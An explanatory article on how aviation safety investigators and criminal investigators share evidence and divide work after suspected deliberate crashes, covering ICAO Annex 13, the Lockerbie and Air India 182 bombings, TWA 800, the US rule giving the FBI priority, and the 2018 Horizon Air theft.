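# How accident investigation bodies handle suspected deliberate acts

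## Safety investigation and criminal inquiry

Accident investigation bodies are government agencies that work out why aircraft crash, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in the United Kingdom and the BEA in France. Investigators gather wreckage, recordings and testimony, write a report, and recommend changes to prevent future accidents. They do not prosecute, and under the international rules they may not set out to assign blame.

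Most crashes result from faults, errors or weather, and the safety investigation system developed around these causes. But bombers, hijackers and, in a few cases, pilots have deliberately destroyed airliners, and the site of such a crash is also a crime scene. Police and prosecutors open a criminal inquiry to establish whether anyone committed an offence and, if so, who. Safety and criminal investigators then need the same wreckage, recorders and witnesses for different purposes.

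If a pilot survives, a safety investigator wants the pilot to talk early and at length, including about any slip that nobody would otherwise discover. A detective has to treat the same pilot as a possible suspect and obtain a statement that a court will accept, and the pilot's lawyer may well advise silence. Safety investigators also want the two "black boxes" read out without delay, while prosecutors want proof that nobody altered either one on the way to the laboratory. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude and control positions, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the sound of the flight deck. Wreckage can cause a similar conflict, because engineers may have to cut open a valve to learn how it failed, which alters an object the police recovered as evidence.

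### The rules in force in 2026

Safety investigations are based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty whose Article 26 obliges the State where an accident happens to hold an inquiry. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, has set out the procedure in an annex to the treaty since 1951. The current version, the thirteenth edition of *Annex 13* (2024), incorporates Amendments 1 to 19 and has applied since 28 November 2024, except for its provisions on remotely piloted aircraft, which apply from 26 November 2026. On 27 March 2026 ICAO announced that its Council had approved Amendment 20, which applies only from 23 November 2028, giving States time to rewrite their laws.

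The annex contains Standards, which use the verb "shall" and bind States, and Recommended Practices, which use "should" and are advisory. Article 38 of the Convention lets a State depart from nearly all the Standards if it notifies ICAO of the difference. In 1951 the Council excluded three duties from this provision, all of them from Article 26: the State where the accident happens must hold an inquiry, let the State that registered the aircraft send observers, and give that State the report.

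Paragraph 3.1 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Paragraph 5.4.1 requires a safety investigation to be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings that do apportion blame. In a note, ICAO suggests that accident investigators run the safety investigation and other experts run the proceedings, with the two groups coordinating at the site and while they gather facts. The two processes therefore have separate staff, purposes and conclusions but share much of the raw evidence. ICAO added the separation rule in 1994 and strengthened it in 2010.

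On a plain reading of the definition of "accident", an airliner that somebody destroys on purpose still calls for a safety investigation. An event needs to meet only one of three criteria: death or serious injury aboard, major structural damage to the aircraft, or the aircraft's disappearance. The first criterion leaves out deaths and injuries that are self-inflicted or inflicted by other people, which seems to exclude those caused by a bombing, but the other two have no exception for deliberate harm.

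### Who leads, and who controls the report

The State of Occurrence, where the crash happened, leads the investigation. It may delegate all or part of the work to another State or to a regional investigation organisation, but it keeps its obligation under the annex. When nobody can definitely place the crash in any State's territory, as in international waters, the State of Registry is responsible for the investigation, and the nearest States must give what help they can.

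| State | Link to the flight | Part in the safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The crash happened on its territory | Opens and runs the investigation, or delegates it |
| Registry | The aircraft is on its register | Leads when the crash lies outside every State's territory; otherwise appoints an accredited representative |
| Operator | The airline has its main place of business there | Appoints an accredited representative |
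| Design and Manufacture | The firms that designed and assembled the aircraft are under its jurisdiction | Each appoints an accredited representative |
| States whose citizens died or suffered serious injury | Nationality of the victims | Appoints an expert, who may visit the site, see the facts cleared for release and receive the final report |

A State takes part in another State's safety investigation through an accredited representative. Representatives may examine the wreckage, attend the recorder read-outs and join the deliberations on causes, but they may not reveal progress or findings without the consent of the State leading the investigation. Criminal inquiries have no equivalent arrangement. Each country's own law determines whether its prosecutors have jurisdiction, and more than one country may claim it over the same crash.

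The leading State also drafts the final report. It sends the draft to the other States in the investigation, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if one of them asks for longer. Until 2024 they all had 60 days. Chakib (2024), an ICAO regional officer, said in the presentation *Amendment to Annex 13 update* that the period was shortened because drafts now arrive much faster than they did by post. The leading State must include the substance of a comment in the report or, if the commenting State prefers, append the comment. ICAO restricts appended comments to specific technical points on which the States could not agree. A State that rejects a finding can therefore have its dissent published, but it has no veto.

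The investigating State should publish its report as soon as possible and, "if possible", within twelve months. If it misses that date, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash, describing the progress of the investigation and any safety issues that have come up. If it publishes neither within a reasonable time, another participating State may ask in writing for consent to release its own statement on the safety issues. If the requesting State receives no reply within thirty days, it may release the statement, but an express refusal blocks it. The provision for such requests is only a recommendation.

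Since 2024, ICAO has also recommended that investigators release facts in the first days after an accident that draws heightened public attention, and publish a preliminary report within thirty days. Chakib explained that the older text did not require them to publish anything before the final report or the first anniversary. The public could therefore wait a year for official information about a crash it already suspected was deliberate.

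### What changes when investigators suspect a crime

Aviation law uses the term "unlawful interference" for hijacking, sabotage and similar acts that endanger a flight. ICAO's security annex, *Annex 17* (2022), contains the rules for guarding against them. Under paragraph 5.11 of Annex 13, if investigators learn or suspect that such an act played a part, the investigator-in-charge must immediately act to inform the aviation security authorities of the States concerned. ICAO introduced this duty before the separation rule, in an amendment that applied from August 1976.

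ICAO checks whether States have a procedure for this. Its training material on that audit question includes a model in which the investigator-in-charge first fills in a form to assess whether the act meets the Annex 17 definition. This step is sensible, but a slow assessment would be hard to reconcile with "immediately".

Paragraph 5.11 requires a notification but does not suspend, transfer or end the safety investigation, and the duty to investigate in paragraph 5.1 has no exception for crimes. National law can give the criminal inquiry priority, as American law does by placing the FBI ahead of the NTSB in suspected criminal cases. In some States, according to ICAO, safety investigations have stopped or passed entirely to other organisations, and the final safety report has appeared late or not at all.

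According to Chakib's *Proposed Amendment to Annex 13*, ICAO's Accident Investigation Panel wanted to close this gap with a note under 5.11 saying that the State of Occurrence is responsible for investigating even when unlawful interference was involved. When ICAO announced the approved changes, it did not mention that note. It emphasised guidance for States with a conflict of interest, which can hand the investigation to another State or invite outside observers. That guidance addresses a different concern, that the State of Occurrence may itself have been involved in downing the aircraft. A working paper for ICAO's 41st Assembly raised this possibility and pointed out that Annex 13 does not fully deal with it.

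When both inquiries go ahead, paragraph 5.10 requires the leading State to recognise the need for coordination between the investigator-in-charge and the judicial authorities, particularly over evidence that needs prompt recording and analysis, such as the identification of victims and the recorder read-outs. ICAO suggests resolving disputes over custody by having an official of the judicial authority carry the recordings to the laboratory, or accompany the wreckage and be present when engineers have to alter it. This preserves the court's chain of custody with little delay to the investigators.

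Access to evidence is the harder problem. Paragraph 5.4.3 entitles investigators to "unrestricted access to all available evidential material without delay", but the companion rule that a judicial inquiry should not impede them is only a recommendation. Chakib noted that the panel also feared authorities could use the word "available" to justify withholding sensitive items, and proposed deleting it. The 2026 amendment has the same aim. The European Union has its own Regulation on how investigators and prosecutors share evidence.

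### Why investigators protect what people tell them

Paragraph 5.12 of the annex lists the records that the State leading the investigation may not release for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides otherwise. The list includes cockpit voice recordings and their transcripts, statements that investigators took from witnesses, medical and private information, air traffic control recordings, the draft report, and the investigators' analysis and opinions. It does not include raw measurements from the flight data recorder, so the annex protects them less than cockpit voice recordings, although a State may choose to protect more than the list requires.

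Before a prosecutor can obtain one of these records, the designated authority, which may be a court, must be satisfied that the proceedings cannot settle a disputed and material fact without it. The authority must then apply what ICAO calls the balancing test and decide whether the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to this investigation and future ones. ICAO lists nine factors to consider, including the requester's intended use, the safeguards against further disclosure, and any urgent need for the record to prevent a serious risk to life. The ninth is whether the record reasonably indicates that the cause may have been gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an act with criminal intent. The authority may have to apply the test twice, once for disclosing the record and once for using it in the proceedings.

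States must not release cockpit audio recordings to the public, though the final report may include the parts of a transcript that are relevant to the analysis. ICAO recommends that States consider protecting investigators from having to give courts their opinion on blame.

These protections are meant more to prevent future accidents than to resolve the present one. The reasoning is that a mechanic or pilot who expects a statement to be used in a prosecution will say less, and investigators will then miss hazards they could have removed. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body, made this argument in 2006, when ICAO adopted legal guidance on protecting such information. Its president said that with confidentiality, "witnesses will be able to talk more freely". ICAO says disclosure "may mean" that people stop being open with investigators. Neither organization gives a measurement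 of the effect. The argument is plausible, and it fits the ordinary case, in which the person who knows most is someone who made a mistake and fears the consequences.

The rationale for confidentiality fits deliberate acts much less well. A person who meant to destroy an aircraft would not volunteer the fact and is often dead, so a promise of confidentiality gets no information from that person and may conceal what happened. ICAO partly recognises this in the ninth factor, but that factor is only one of several and has no fixed weight. Confidentiality still matters once investigators suspect intent, because they need to hear from colleagues, doctors and managers who may have noticed something beforehand, and some of these people will fear for their own jobs or licences.

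### Act, intent and motive

People tend to confuse three questions about a suspicious crash: who did what, whether that person meant the result, and why. Suppose a cargo aircraft loses cabin pressure, the crew pass out, and the aircraft flies on until it runs out of fuel. Investigators find a cabin valve locked open, and a hangar camera shows a mechanic opening it the night before. The footage shows what he did but not whether he meant the result, because the work card may have called for an open valve during a test and he may have forgotten to close it. Suppose instead that he came back after a colleague had signed off the work and opened the valve again, with no task that required it. Intent then looks likely, but his motive is still unknown. It might be a grudge or a debt, or investigators may never find one.

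A safety body can do a good deal without knowing whether an act was deliberate. It can recommend a second check of the valve before departure, which would catch a mechanic's oversight and perhaps sabotage. But tighter control of who enters the hangar after sign-off makes sense mainly if the mechanic acted deliberately. Safety investigators therefore need to ask about intent to help prevent future accidents, even though assigning blame is somebody else's job. Motive matters less for prevention, except where it points to warning signs that an employer or a doctor could have acted on.

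Annex 13's definition of "causes" covers actions and omissions that led to the accident, whether or not anyone intended the result, and identifying a cause does not imply criminal liability. An investigator can therefore name a mechanic's opening of a valve as a cause without making a finding about the mechanic's purpose. If the investigator does want to address purpose, ICAO's chapters on the investigation and the final report set no standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a body may state a finding.

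## Pan Am 103: from wreckage to murder inquiry

On 23 June 1985, Air India Flight 182, a Boeing 747, broke up at 31,000 feet off the coast of Ireland and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 329 people aboard. It had left Toronto for Montreal and London with a suitcase whose owner was not on the aircraft. Because the aircraft crashed outside any State's territory, India led the safety investigation as the State of Registry, through a judicial inquiry in New Delhi under Justice B. N. Kirpal. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board submitted its own findings.

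The accident database Aviation Safety Network reproduces the board's findings in *Unlawful Interference Boeing 747-237B VT-EFO, Sunday 23 June 1985*. The board found that both cargo holds had ruptured before the aircraft hit the water, and it saw no evidence that a structural failure had come first. It cited "considerable circumstantial and other evidence" that an explosion in the forward hold had started the break-up. In the last finding listed, the board conceded that this evidence was "not conclusive" but added that the evidence did not support any other conclusion.

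Kirpal heard similar evidence. In January, *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that Bernard Caiger, a consultant to the Canadian board, had told the inquiry of a loud sound, possibly an explosion, just before the cockpit voice recorder stopped. Five Indian scientists had already reported that an explosion had apparently occurred in the front hold. The following month Kirpal found, without the board's reservation, that a bomb in that hold had destroyed the aircraft.

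The two bodies agreed on the probable cause but disagreed on whether they had enough evidence to state it outright. Most of the wreckage lay about two kilometres down, and investigators raised only a small part of it. The Canadian board therefore relied heavily on ruling out other causes, a method that can mislead if the list of possible causes is incomplete. The criminal courts later accepted that there had been a bomb. In 2005 a Canadian judge found that it had travelled in a bag checked in under the name "M. Singh", but he acquitted the two men on trial. According to extracts that Outlook India published in 2010, a Canadian commission of inquiry blamed a "cascading series of errors" by the government, the police and the security service for allowing the attack.

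After the Air India 182 crash, the AAIB informally asked the Royal Armaments Research and Development Establishment (RARDE), a British government laboratory, whether investigators could use a flight recorder to distinguish a bomb from a structural failure. A bomb briefly raises the cabin pressure, while a ruptured hull lowers it, so a sensor that recorded the initial change might show which had happened even if the wreckage stayed on the sea bed. Aircraft still had no such sensor three and a half years later, when Pan Am 103, also a 747, broke up at the same altitude.

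### The search around Lockerbie

Pan Am Flight 103 took off from London Heathrow for New York at 18:25 on 21 December 1988 and disappeared from radar just before 19:03. Most of the large wreckage fell on and around the Scottish town of Lockerbie. All 259 people aboard and 11 residents died. The AAIB heard of the loss at 19:40. Robinson, in *An Air Accident Investigator’s Lockerbie Christmas*, recalled that the duty co-ordinator rang him half an hour later to say that a 747 had vanished from radar.

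Ken Smart, later the AAIB's chief inspector, described the first days in a 1997 article, which the blog The Lockerbie Case excerpted as *The AAIB technical investigation* (2016). Ten AAIB inspectors reached Lockerbie at 01:30 and spent the night assessing the task and coordinating with the police. From the start, both organisations considered sabotage and structural failure as possible causes. The police would run a criminal inquiry if it was sabotage, while the AAIB would lead a structural failure investigation under the civil accident regulations. Because detectives were already at the scene, the AAIB's duty to inform the security authorities was little more than a formality.

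The police and the AAIB could both start work before they knew the cause, because both needed a record of where every piece had fallen. The police would use it to preserve evidence for a court, and the AAIB would use it to work out the order in which the aircraft came apart. A 115-knot wind at cruising altitude had carried light debris some 130 kilometres to the east coast of England. The search area covered 840 square miles, including part of one of Europe's largest planted forests. The Royal Air Force photographed the ground from the air, military interpreters studied the pictures, and teams on foot identified and logged what they found. About 2,000 people were working on the site at the peak.

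On 26 December searchers recovered a small section of baggage container from open country east of the town, with marks typical of a nearby high-explosive detonation. Forensic scientists confirmed the cause within a day, and on 28 December, a week after the crash, the AAIB announced that an explosive device had gone off aboard the aircraft.

Smart wrote that the AAIB then decided its investigation needed "clear boundaries" so that it would not conflict with the criminal one. The AAIB would determine where in the aircraft the device had been, how the structure broke up, and what could be done to protect other aircraft against explosives. The police would find out who had made the bomb and how it got aboard.

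An announcement after one week carried some risk. The aircraft had flown since 1970, and early 747s were known for bonding failures in the joints between skin panels. A mistake about the explosive might have drawn attention away from a weakness in aircraft still in service. The AAIB kept looking for such a weakness. Its *Report on the accident to Boeing 747-121, N739PA at Lockerbie* (1990) describes light corrosion that would not have significantly weakened the hull, and a single fatigue crack, less than three inches long and far from the blast. The AAIB found no defect that could have contributed to the crash. It also checked four items of space debris that had re-entered the atmosphere that day.

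### How investigators located the bomb

The wreckage went to an army ammunition depot at Longtown, about 20 miles from Lockerbie, where staff laid out roughly 90% of the hull on the floor in its original arrangement. On the lower left side, ahead of the wing, they found a small hole where an explosion had shattered the skin, mostly into tiny fragments. The metal around the hole was pitted and sooty, and the AAIB compared the damage to the effect of a very large shotgun fired from inside. Beyond the pitted area, the skin had torn in a star pattern and curled outwards. Chemical analysis confirmed explosive residues in the soot.

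Inspectors got a more exact answer from the baggage containers, as the AAIB described in an appendix, *Baggage container examination, reconstruction and relationship to the aircraft structure* (1990). They could tell the two holds' containers apart because those from the rear hold had fallen almost entirely on Lockerbie, crushed and covered in mud, while those from the forward hold lay along the southern trail in larger torn pieces. They then sorted the forward pieces by the serial numbers painted on the containers. Only two containers, the metal AVE 4041 and the fibreglass AVN 7511, had blast damage. Pan Am's loading records showed them next to each other on the left side of the forward hold.

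Inspectors rebuilt the damaged containers on wooden frames and identified about 85% of container AVE 4041. Its floor was badly torn and blackened in the rear corner nearest the aircraft's skin, and blast from that corner had punched a hole about eight inches square through the face of the fibreglass container behind it. Most of the distorted floor lacked the direct blast marks found on the surrounding metal, so the inspectors inferred that a piece of luggage had shielded it. They concluded that the bag with the bomb had been close to the floor but not directly on it. This mattered to the criminal inquiry because prosecutors believed the bomb had arrived on a connecting flight from Frankfurt, and handlers at Heathrow had loaded baggage from that flight on top of cases already in the container.

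The AAIB also moved a 65-foot section of fuselage to its base at Farnborough and attached the pieces to a full-size frame, a method Dutch investigators used again for MH17. The AAIB hung each skin panel from the point where it had last been attached, which showed the direction of tearing. When investigators put the container floor back in place, scrape marks on it matched marks on the aircraft. The blast was centred at station 700, about 700 inches behind a reference point near the nose, and some 25 inches in from the skin.

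The flight recorders did not establish any of this. Both simply stopped at 19:02:50. The voice recorder had captured a loud sound at the very end, but the AAIB could not tell whether it came from the explosion or from the structure breaking up, and it concluded that the recorders gave no positive evidence of an explosion. To link the sound to the bomb, investigators had to compare two estimates of the aircraft's position:

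- From the last full radar return they projected the flight forward for 3.1 seconds at 434 knots. This gave the aircraft's position at the moment of the sound, to within 525 metres.
- They plotted where eleven items had landed, all of them either marked by the explosive or from the structure right beside those that were. These pieces had left the aircraft first and had fallen along a nearly straight line. Where that line crossed the radar track, the bomb had gone off.

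The second position was well within the margin of error of the first. The AAIB concluded there could be "no doubt" that the sound was directly associated with the detonation. It also used the same line to time the break-up. Pieces from further along the fuselage had landed further from the line. By dividing those distances by the aircraft's speed, the AAIB calculated that the nose had come off within two to three seconds.

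### What the AAIB reported, and what it left out

The AAIB published its report in 1990. In a one-sentence statement of cause, it attributed the break-up to "the detonation of an improvised explosive device" in a baggage container on the left side of the forward hold at station 700. The AAIB named no suspect, group or country and did not discuss intent. It wrote that airport security and the criminal aspects were the subject of a separate investigation.

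All five recommendations concerned aircraft and their equipment. Some flight data recorders held incoming measurements in temporary memory, which could lose up to 1.2 seconds of data when the power failed. The AAIB recommended that manufacturers make this memory permanent and that regulators reconsider allowing the temporary kind. It also asked regulators to consider a backup supply that would keep the voice recorder running for up to a minute. The fourth recommendation was that the government fund the research into pressure pulses that had begun informally after Air India 182. The AAIB considered this important because, if Pan Am 103 had come down at sea, searchers would very probably not have recovered the relatively few items with traces of explosive, but would probably have recovered the recorders, which have underwater beacons.

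The fifth recommendation was for a systematic study of how to make aircraft better able to survive a bomb. The explosion opened a hole in the fuselage about 17 feet by 5, and normal cabin pressure then helped drive cracks well beyond it. Shock waves also travelled through the spaces behind the cargo lining and tore off panels far from the bomb. A later study published by the CAA, the UK aviation regulator, also concluded that an explosion and normal cabin pressure together can destroy a fuselage. In May 1997 researchers set off four charges at once in a pressurised 747 at Bruntingthorpe airfield in England. According to FlightGlobal, the testing agencies said that three of the charges caused negligible damage, and initial assessments suggested that Pan Am 103 might well have landed safely with the protective technology used in the test.

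The AAIB accepted in its report that the most effective protection was to keep explosives off aircraft, but it made no recommendation about baggage screening because security belonged to the police investigation. A Scottish fatal accident inquiry and a US presidential commission examined airport security instead. This division kept the AAIB out of the police's work, but it left the measure most likely to prevent another bombing out of the safety report.

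The division between the AAIB and the police held because the physical evidence settled the cause without any judgement about a crew member's state of mind. The voice recording contained nothing unusual in the pilots' behaviour, and the cockpit switches were set for normal cruise. The AAIB could establish that there had been a bomb and leave intent to the police, for whom plastic explosive packed into a radio was itself strong evidence of it. The AAIB's remaining questions, such as how the fuselage failed, did not depend on who had planted the device. Investigators of Air India 182 had faced the same kind of event, but not all of them were willing to state the cause outright, largely because the aircraft had fallen into deep water.

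The two sides still needed each other's skills. While rebuilding AVE 4041, an AAIB inspector found an object trapped in the folds of a buckled piece of its skin. RARDE's scientists identified it as part of a particular type of radio-cassette player and concluded that the bomb had been built into one.

### Camp Zeist and the later appeals

Detectives and forensic scientists used that fragment and others to try to identify the people responsible. Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah, in 1991. Libya surrendered them in 1999, and three Scottish judges tried them without a jury at Camp Zeist, a former military base in the Netherlands.

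AAIB inspectors gave evidence at the trial as witnesses of fact and as engineers. The trial judgment names Mr Claiden, an AAIB engineering inspector, as the person mainly responsible for reassembling the containers, and adopts the finding that only two had unusual damage. According to a later court decision, *Abdelbaset Ali Mohamed Al Megrah v HMA* (2020), the trial judges accepted that the bomb had been inside a Toshiba radio-cassette player, in a brown Samsonite suitcase in container AVE 4041. The suitcase had also held 12 items of clothing from a shop in Malta.

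On 31 January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. Greenstock, the British ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council the same day in *Lettre datée du 31 janvier 2001* (2001). The review commission's *Statement of Reasons* (2012) gives Megrahi's sentence as life with a minimum of 27 years. Five appeal judges upheld the conviction in the High Court of Justiciary's *Opinion of the Court* (2002).

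The commission sent the case back to the court in 2007. Megrahi abandoned that appeal in 2009, shortly before the Scottish government released him because he was dying of cancer. He died in 2012. His lawyers' *Summary of Grounds of Appeal* (2012) mentions further grounds about the forensic evidence, but the lawyers chose not to publish those grounds at that stage. The commission referred the case again in 2020 for a posthumous appeal, which the High Court rejected (Scottish Legal News, *High Court rejects final posthumous appeal against Lockerbie bomber’s conviction*).

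The arguments in that appeal concerned whether Megrahi had bought the clothes. *Judgment Summaries* (Judiciary of Scotland, 2021) sets out the two grounds. The first was that no reasonable jury could have convicted him, because the identification by Toni Gauci, the Maltese shopkeeper, was weak. The second was that prosecutors had failed to disclose the content of CIA cables, as well as documents that were mostly about the reliability of that identification.

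Critics have also attacked the evidence of a circuit board fragment, which scientists found in a piece of the clothing and prosecutors matched to a timer that a Swiss company had supplied to Libya. *Lockerbie bombing case*, a critical account in City Security Magazine, questions who found the fragment, when, and whether anyone tested it for explosives. It cites a Strathclyde University analysis from May 2000 that found no sign the fragment had been next to an explosion. It also repeats a claim by Edwin Bollier, who ran the Swiss company, that the fragment he first saw was brown and the one at the trial was green. The trial judges found Bollier unreliable, but the questions about the handling of the fragment do not depend on him.

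If the critics were right, the evidence linking the bomb to Libya would be weaker, but the AAIB's finding would stand. It rests on the torn fuselage, the two containers and the explosive residues, and does not depend on the timer or on whether Gauci identified the right man. Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing in 2003 and paid US$2.7 billion in compensation, although a government's admission does not show which individuals took part.

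### The case against Masud

The United States has charged a third Libyan, Abu Agila Masud, with building the bomb. He has been in American custody since 2022 and has pleaded not guilty to two charges of destroying an aircraft resulting in death, which carry a maximum sentence of life. KSL's *Lockerbie bombing trial postponed by US judge days before start* reports that prosecutors rely on a confession they say he made to a Libyan police officer in 2012, and that his lawyers dispute its credibility. The defence could easily point to its timing, the year after rebels overthrew the government he is said to have served.

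Age has made the evidence harder to use. On 19 August 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich warned prosecutors about properly authenticating their evidence, which means proving that each exhibit is what they claim it is (Combs, 2026, *Judge in Lockerbie trial tells prosecutors 'proceed at your own peril'*). Five days later, and two days before jury selection, she postponed the trial. New evidence had emerged that neither side had known about, and the defence wanted time to examine it (Arab News, 2026, *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect’s trial is delayed*). At a hearing on 15 September, Friedrich said the trial might start on 11 or 19 January 2027 and last about two months (The Straits Times, *US trial of alleged Lockerbie bomb-maker may begin in January*).

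## TWA 800 and the American rule on FBI priority

On 17 July 1996, Trans World Airlines Flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, broke up about 13,760 feet above the Atlantic off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Both recorders had stopped without warning, as Pan Am 103's had, and the wreckage lay over an area about four miles by three and a half. The flight had left late, partly because staff suspected that a bag was travelling without its owner. They pulled the bag, then confirmed that the passenger was aboard.

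The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) gives other reasons why people suspected a bomb or a missile. The United States was hosting the Olympics that summer, the flight was international, and the break-up was sudden. Many witnesses had also seen a streak of light in the sky before a fireball.

The FBI ran a criminal inquiry alongside the safety investigation for 16 months. Federal law in 1996 gave the NTSB priority over investigations by other federal agencies, with no exception for suspected crimes. But it also let those agencies investigate and question witnesses themselves. In practice, the NTSB deferred to the FBI on witnesses, while the two worked together on the wreckage.

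### The witnesses

The NTSB normally works through a party system, in which the airline, the manufacturer and the unions lend specialists to its investigating groups. Soon after the crash it announced a group to interview witnesses. Federal criminal investigators wanted the accounts kept confidential, and the Board deferred to them. One of its investigators read the FBI's interview notes and briefed his colleagues. At first the parties saw none of the accounts.

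In November 1996 the FBI agreed to show the Board the witness documents with the names blacked out, and they conducted a few interviews together. The Board planned to present the witness evidence at its public hearing in December 1997, but the FBI objected, and the Board left the subject out. By then the FBI had ended its active inquiry, though it said it would resume if new information justified doing so. In April 1998 the FBI gave the Board documents that it could publish.

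The FBI documents contained 736 witness accounts, all of them summaries. Agents had written these mostly in their own words and had not asked the witnesses to check them. Because about 21 months had passed since the crash, the Board chose not to interview most of the witnesses itself and relied on the summaries as the best evidence available.

Of the witness accounts, 258 described a streak of light. The Board concluded that most of these witnesses had probably seen the burning aircraft, which flew on for a time after its nose broke off. The CIA reviewed the evidence at the FBI's request and studied 58 witnesses who had heard something. It reasoned that the sound of the explosion had taken more than 40 seconds to reach them, so whatever they saw when they heard it had happened well after the explosion. However, the FBI had given the CIA only some of the documents, and 38 of the 258 accounts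 described a streak that rose vertically or nearly so.

In April 2000 the Board arranged three missile launches at a Florida air base just after sunset. Observers up to 14 nautical miles away saw a rising light each time, although they knew where to look and could hear the countdown. The test showed that witnesses on Long Island could have seen a missile if there had been one. Because the test could not rule out a missile, the Board relied on the wreckage to do so.

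### The wreckage and the traces of explosive

Divers, remotely operated vehicles and finally scallop trawlers recovered more than 95% of the aircraft over ten months. Specialists from the NTSB, the FBI, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, the Defense Department and the outside parties examined it in a hangar at Calverton, New York. They looked for the kind of damage that had identified the bomb at Lockerbie and found none. A forensic group that included the FBI compared the victims' injuries with their seat assignments and found that the injuries did not cluster near any one point.

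Navy weapons experts found no holes made by high-speed warhead fragments. The Board also considered whether a missile had missed and then self-destructed nearby. It calculated that the missile would have had to explode within 40 feet of the centre fuel tank to send a fragment into it. The Navy experts judged it highly improbable that such an explosion would leave no other holes in the aircraft.

The evidence of a deliberate act came from the FBI's laboratory, which found traces of explosives on three pieces of wreckage, one of a canvas-like material and two from floor panels. The traces had two possible innocent sources. The aircraft had carried troops during the Gulf War in 1991, and about a month before the crash a police officer had hidden five packages of explosive, one of them cracked, in the cabin to train a sniffer dog.

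Neither explanation fits well with tests by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which found that explosives placed on cloth and aluminium left no trace after two days in seawater. Searchers recovered very few pieces in the first two days, and those were floating, so the three contaminated pieces had very probably been under water for longer. The Board thought it quite possible that the traces came from military personnel, ships and trucks used in the recovery, which had often handled or carried explosives, but it could not establish the exact source.

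The same tests limit what investigators can conclude from residue after any crash at sea. A trace on wreckage from the sea bed may be contamination, and a lack of residue does not rule out a bomb. The Board gave the TWA traces little weight because nothing else supported them, not even the structure of the three pieces on which they were found. At Lockerbie, by contrast, the residue came from metal that an explosion had also pitted and torn.

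### The fuel-tank explosion

The Board adopted its finding on 23 August 2000: the fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded. It had several reasons for this conclusion:

- The first pieces to leave the aircraft came from in and around that tank. A beam inside it had swung forward and left marks across the wall in front.
- The tank was almost empty, and air-conditioning units beneath it had run for about two and a half hours at the gate. In test flights that recreated the conditions, the vapour reached between 101 and 127°F (38 to 53°C). Laboratory tests showed that it could burn at 96.4°F.
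- Burning a similar mixture produced a pressure of at least 39 pounds per square inch. According to Boeing, the beam would fail at between 20 and 25.
- The last sound on the cockpit voice recorder rose and faded more slowly than those from Pan Am 103 and Air India 182. It was closer to the sound from a Philippine Airlines 737 whose centre tank had exploded at Manila in 1990.

The ignition source is less certain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the finding, it was probably a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into the tank through the fuel-gauge wiring. Investigators recovered only about half of the centre tank's gauge wiring and found no sign of arcing on it. One member of the group that examined the electrical systems had written a note about arcing on gauge wires from the left wing, which shared a circuit with the centre tank. Investigators later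 could not find that piece of wire, and members of the group disagreed about whether they had seen any arcing.

The Board acted on the hazard before the FBI had finished its investigation. In 1996 it recommended that the FAA reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks, and in April 1997 the FAA asked for public comment. An advisory group found in 1998 that centre tanks with air-conditioning units underneath held flammable vapour for about 30% of the fleet's operating time, compared with about 7% for wing tanks.

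### What Congress enacted

Congress changed the law on 1 November 2000, ten weeks after the Board adopted the TWA report and about a year after officials argued over whether to hand the EgyptAir 990 investigation to the FBI. Under the new provision, section 1131(a)(2)(B) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General decides, after consulting the Board's chairman, whether circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. If so, the Attorney General notifies the Board, which must give up investigative priority to the FBI.

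The threshold is low because the circumstances need only reasonably indicate that a crime *may* have caused the accident. The Attorney General does not have to think a crime is the most likely explanation. The Attorney General must consult the chairman, but the chairman cannot veto the decision. The act must also be intentional, which excludes crimes of negligence.

Under the provision, the Board keeps its authority to continue the safety investigation after giving up priority. Other agencies still may not take part in its decision on probable cause, the formal statement of why an accident happened. Both sides must exchange relevant information in a timely manner. The provision does not define "priority" and has no procedure for returning it to the Board if the suspicion proves wrong.

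Congress added a milder measure in subparagraph (C). If a federal law enforcement agency merely suspects an intentional crime and notifies the Board, the Board keeps its investigative priority but must consult that agency and take the steps needed to preserve evidence of the crime.

The two agencies already had a 1977 agreement on accident investigations. In the 2000 Act Congress gave them a year to revise it, and in 2003 it ordered another revision to reflect changes to the law on helping victims' families. In August 2005 the NTSB held a week of joint training with the FBI's evidence teams, which covered the agreements between the agencies and included a session called "Accident vs. crime". A 2021 agreement between the Board and the workplace safety agency, published by OSHA (2021), restates the Board's priority, with exceptions for intentional criminal acts and certain major marine casualties.

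### September 2001 and the stolen Q400

Ten months after the law changed, hijackers crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001. It was clear without an accident investigation that the crashes were deliberate. The FBI led the investigation, and the NTSB helped with the flight recorders and studied the flight paths. The NTSB did not determine a probable cause or publish an accident report for any of the four crashes, although the new provision would have allowed it to continue its own investigations.

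The Horizon Air case in 2018 required a judgement about one person's intent. On 10 August Richard Russell, a 28-year-old ground worker, stole an empty Q400 turboprop from Seattle–Tacoma airport. According to GeekWire, an FBI timeline had him taking off 14 minutes after he entered the aircraft. He crashed on a small island in Puget Sound and died. KNKX's *FBI* (2018) reported that he had no formal flight training but had searched online for instructional videos.

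The FBI published its conclusions in November, after three months. Good Morning America's *Airline employee that stole Horizon Air passenger plane acted alone* reported that the FBI drew on the NTSB's review of both recorders, but the FBI itself stated that "the final descent to the ground was intentional." It reasoned that Russell had enough time and energy to pull back the control column and climb, but the column stayed forward (quoted in ABC News, 2018).

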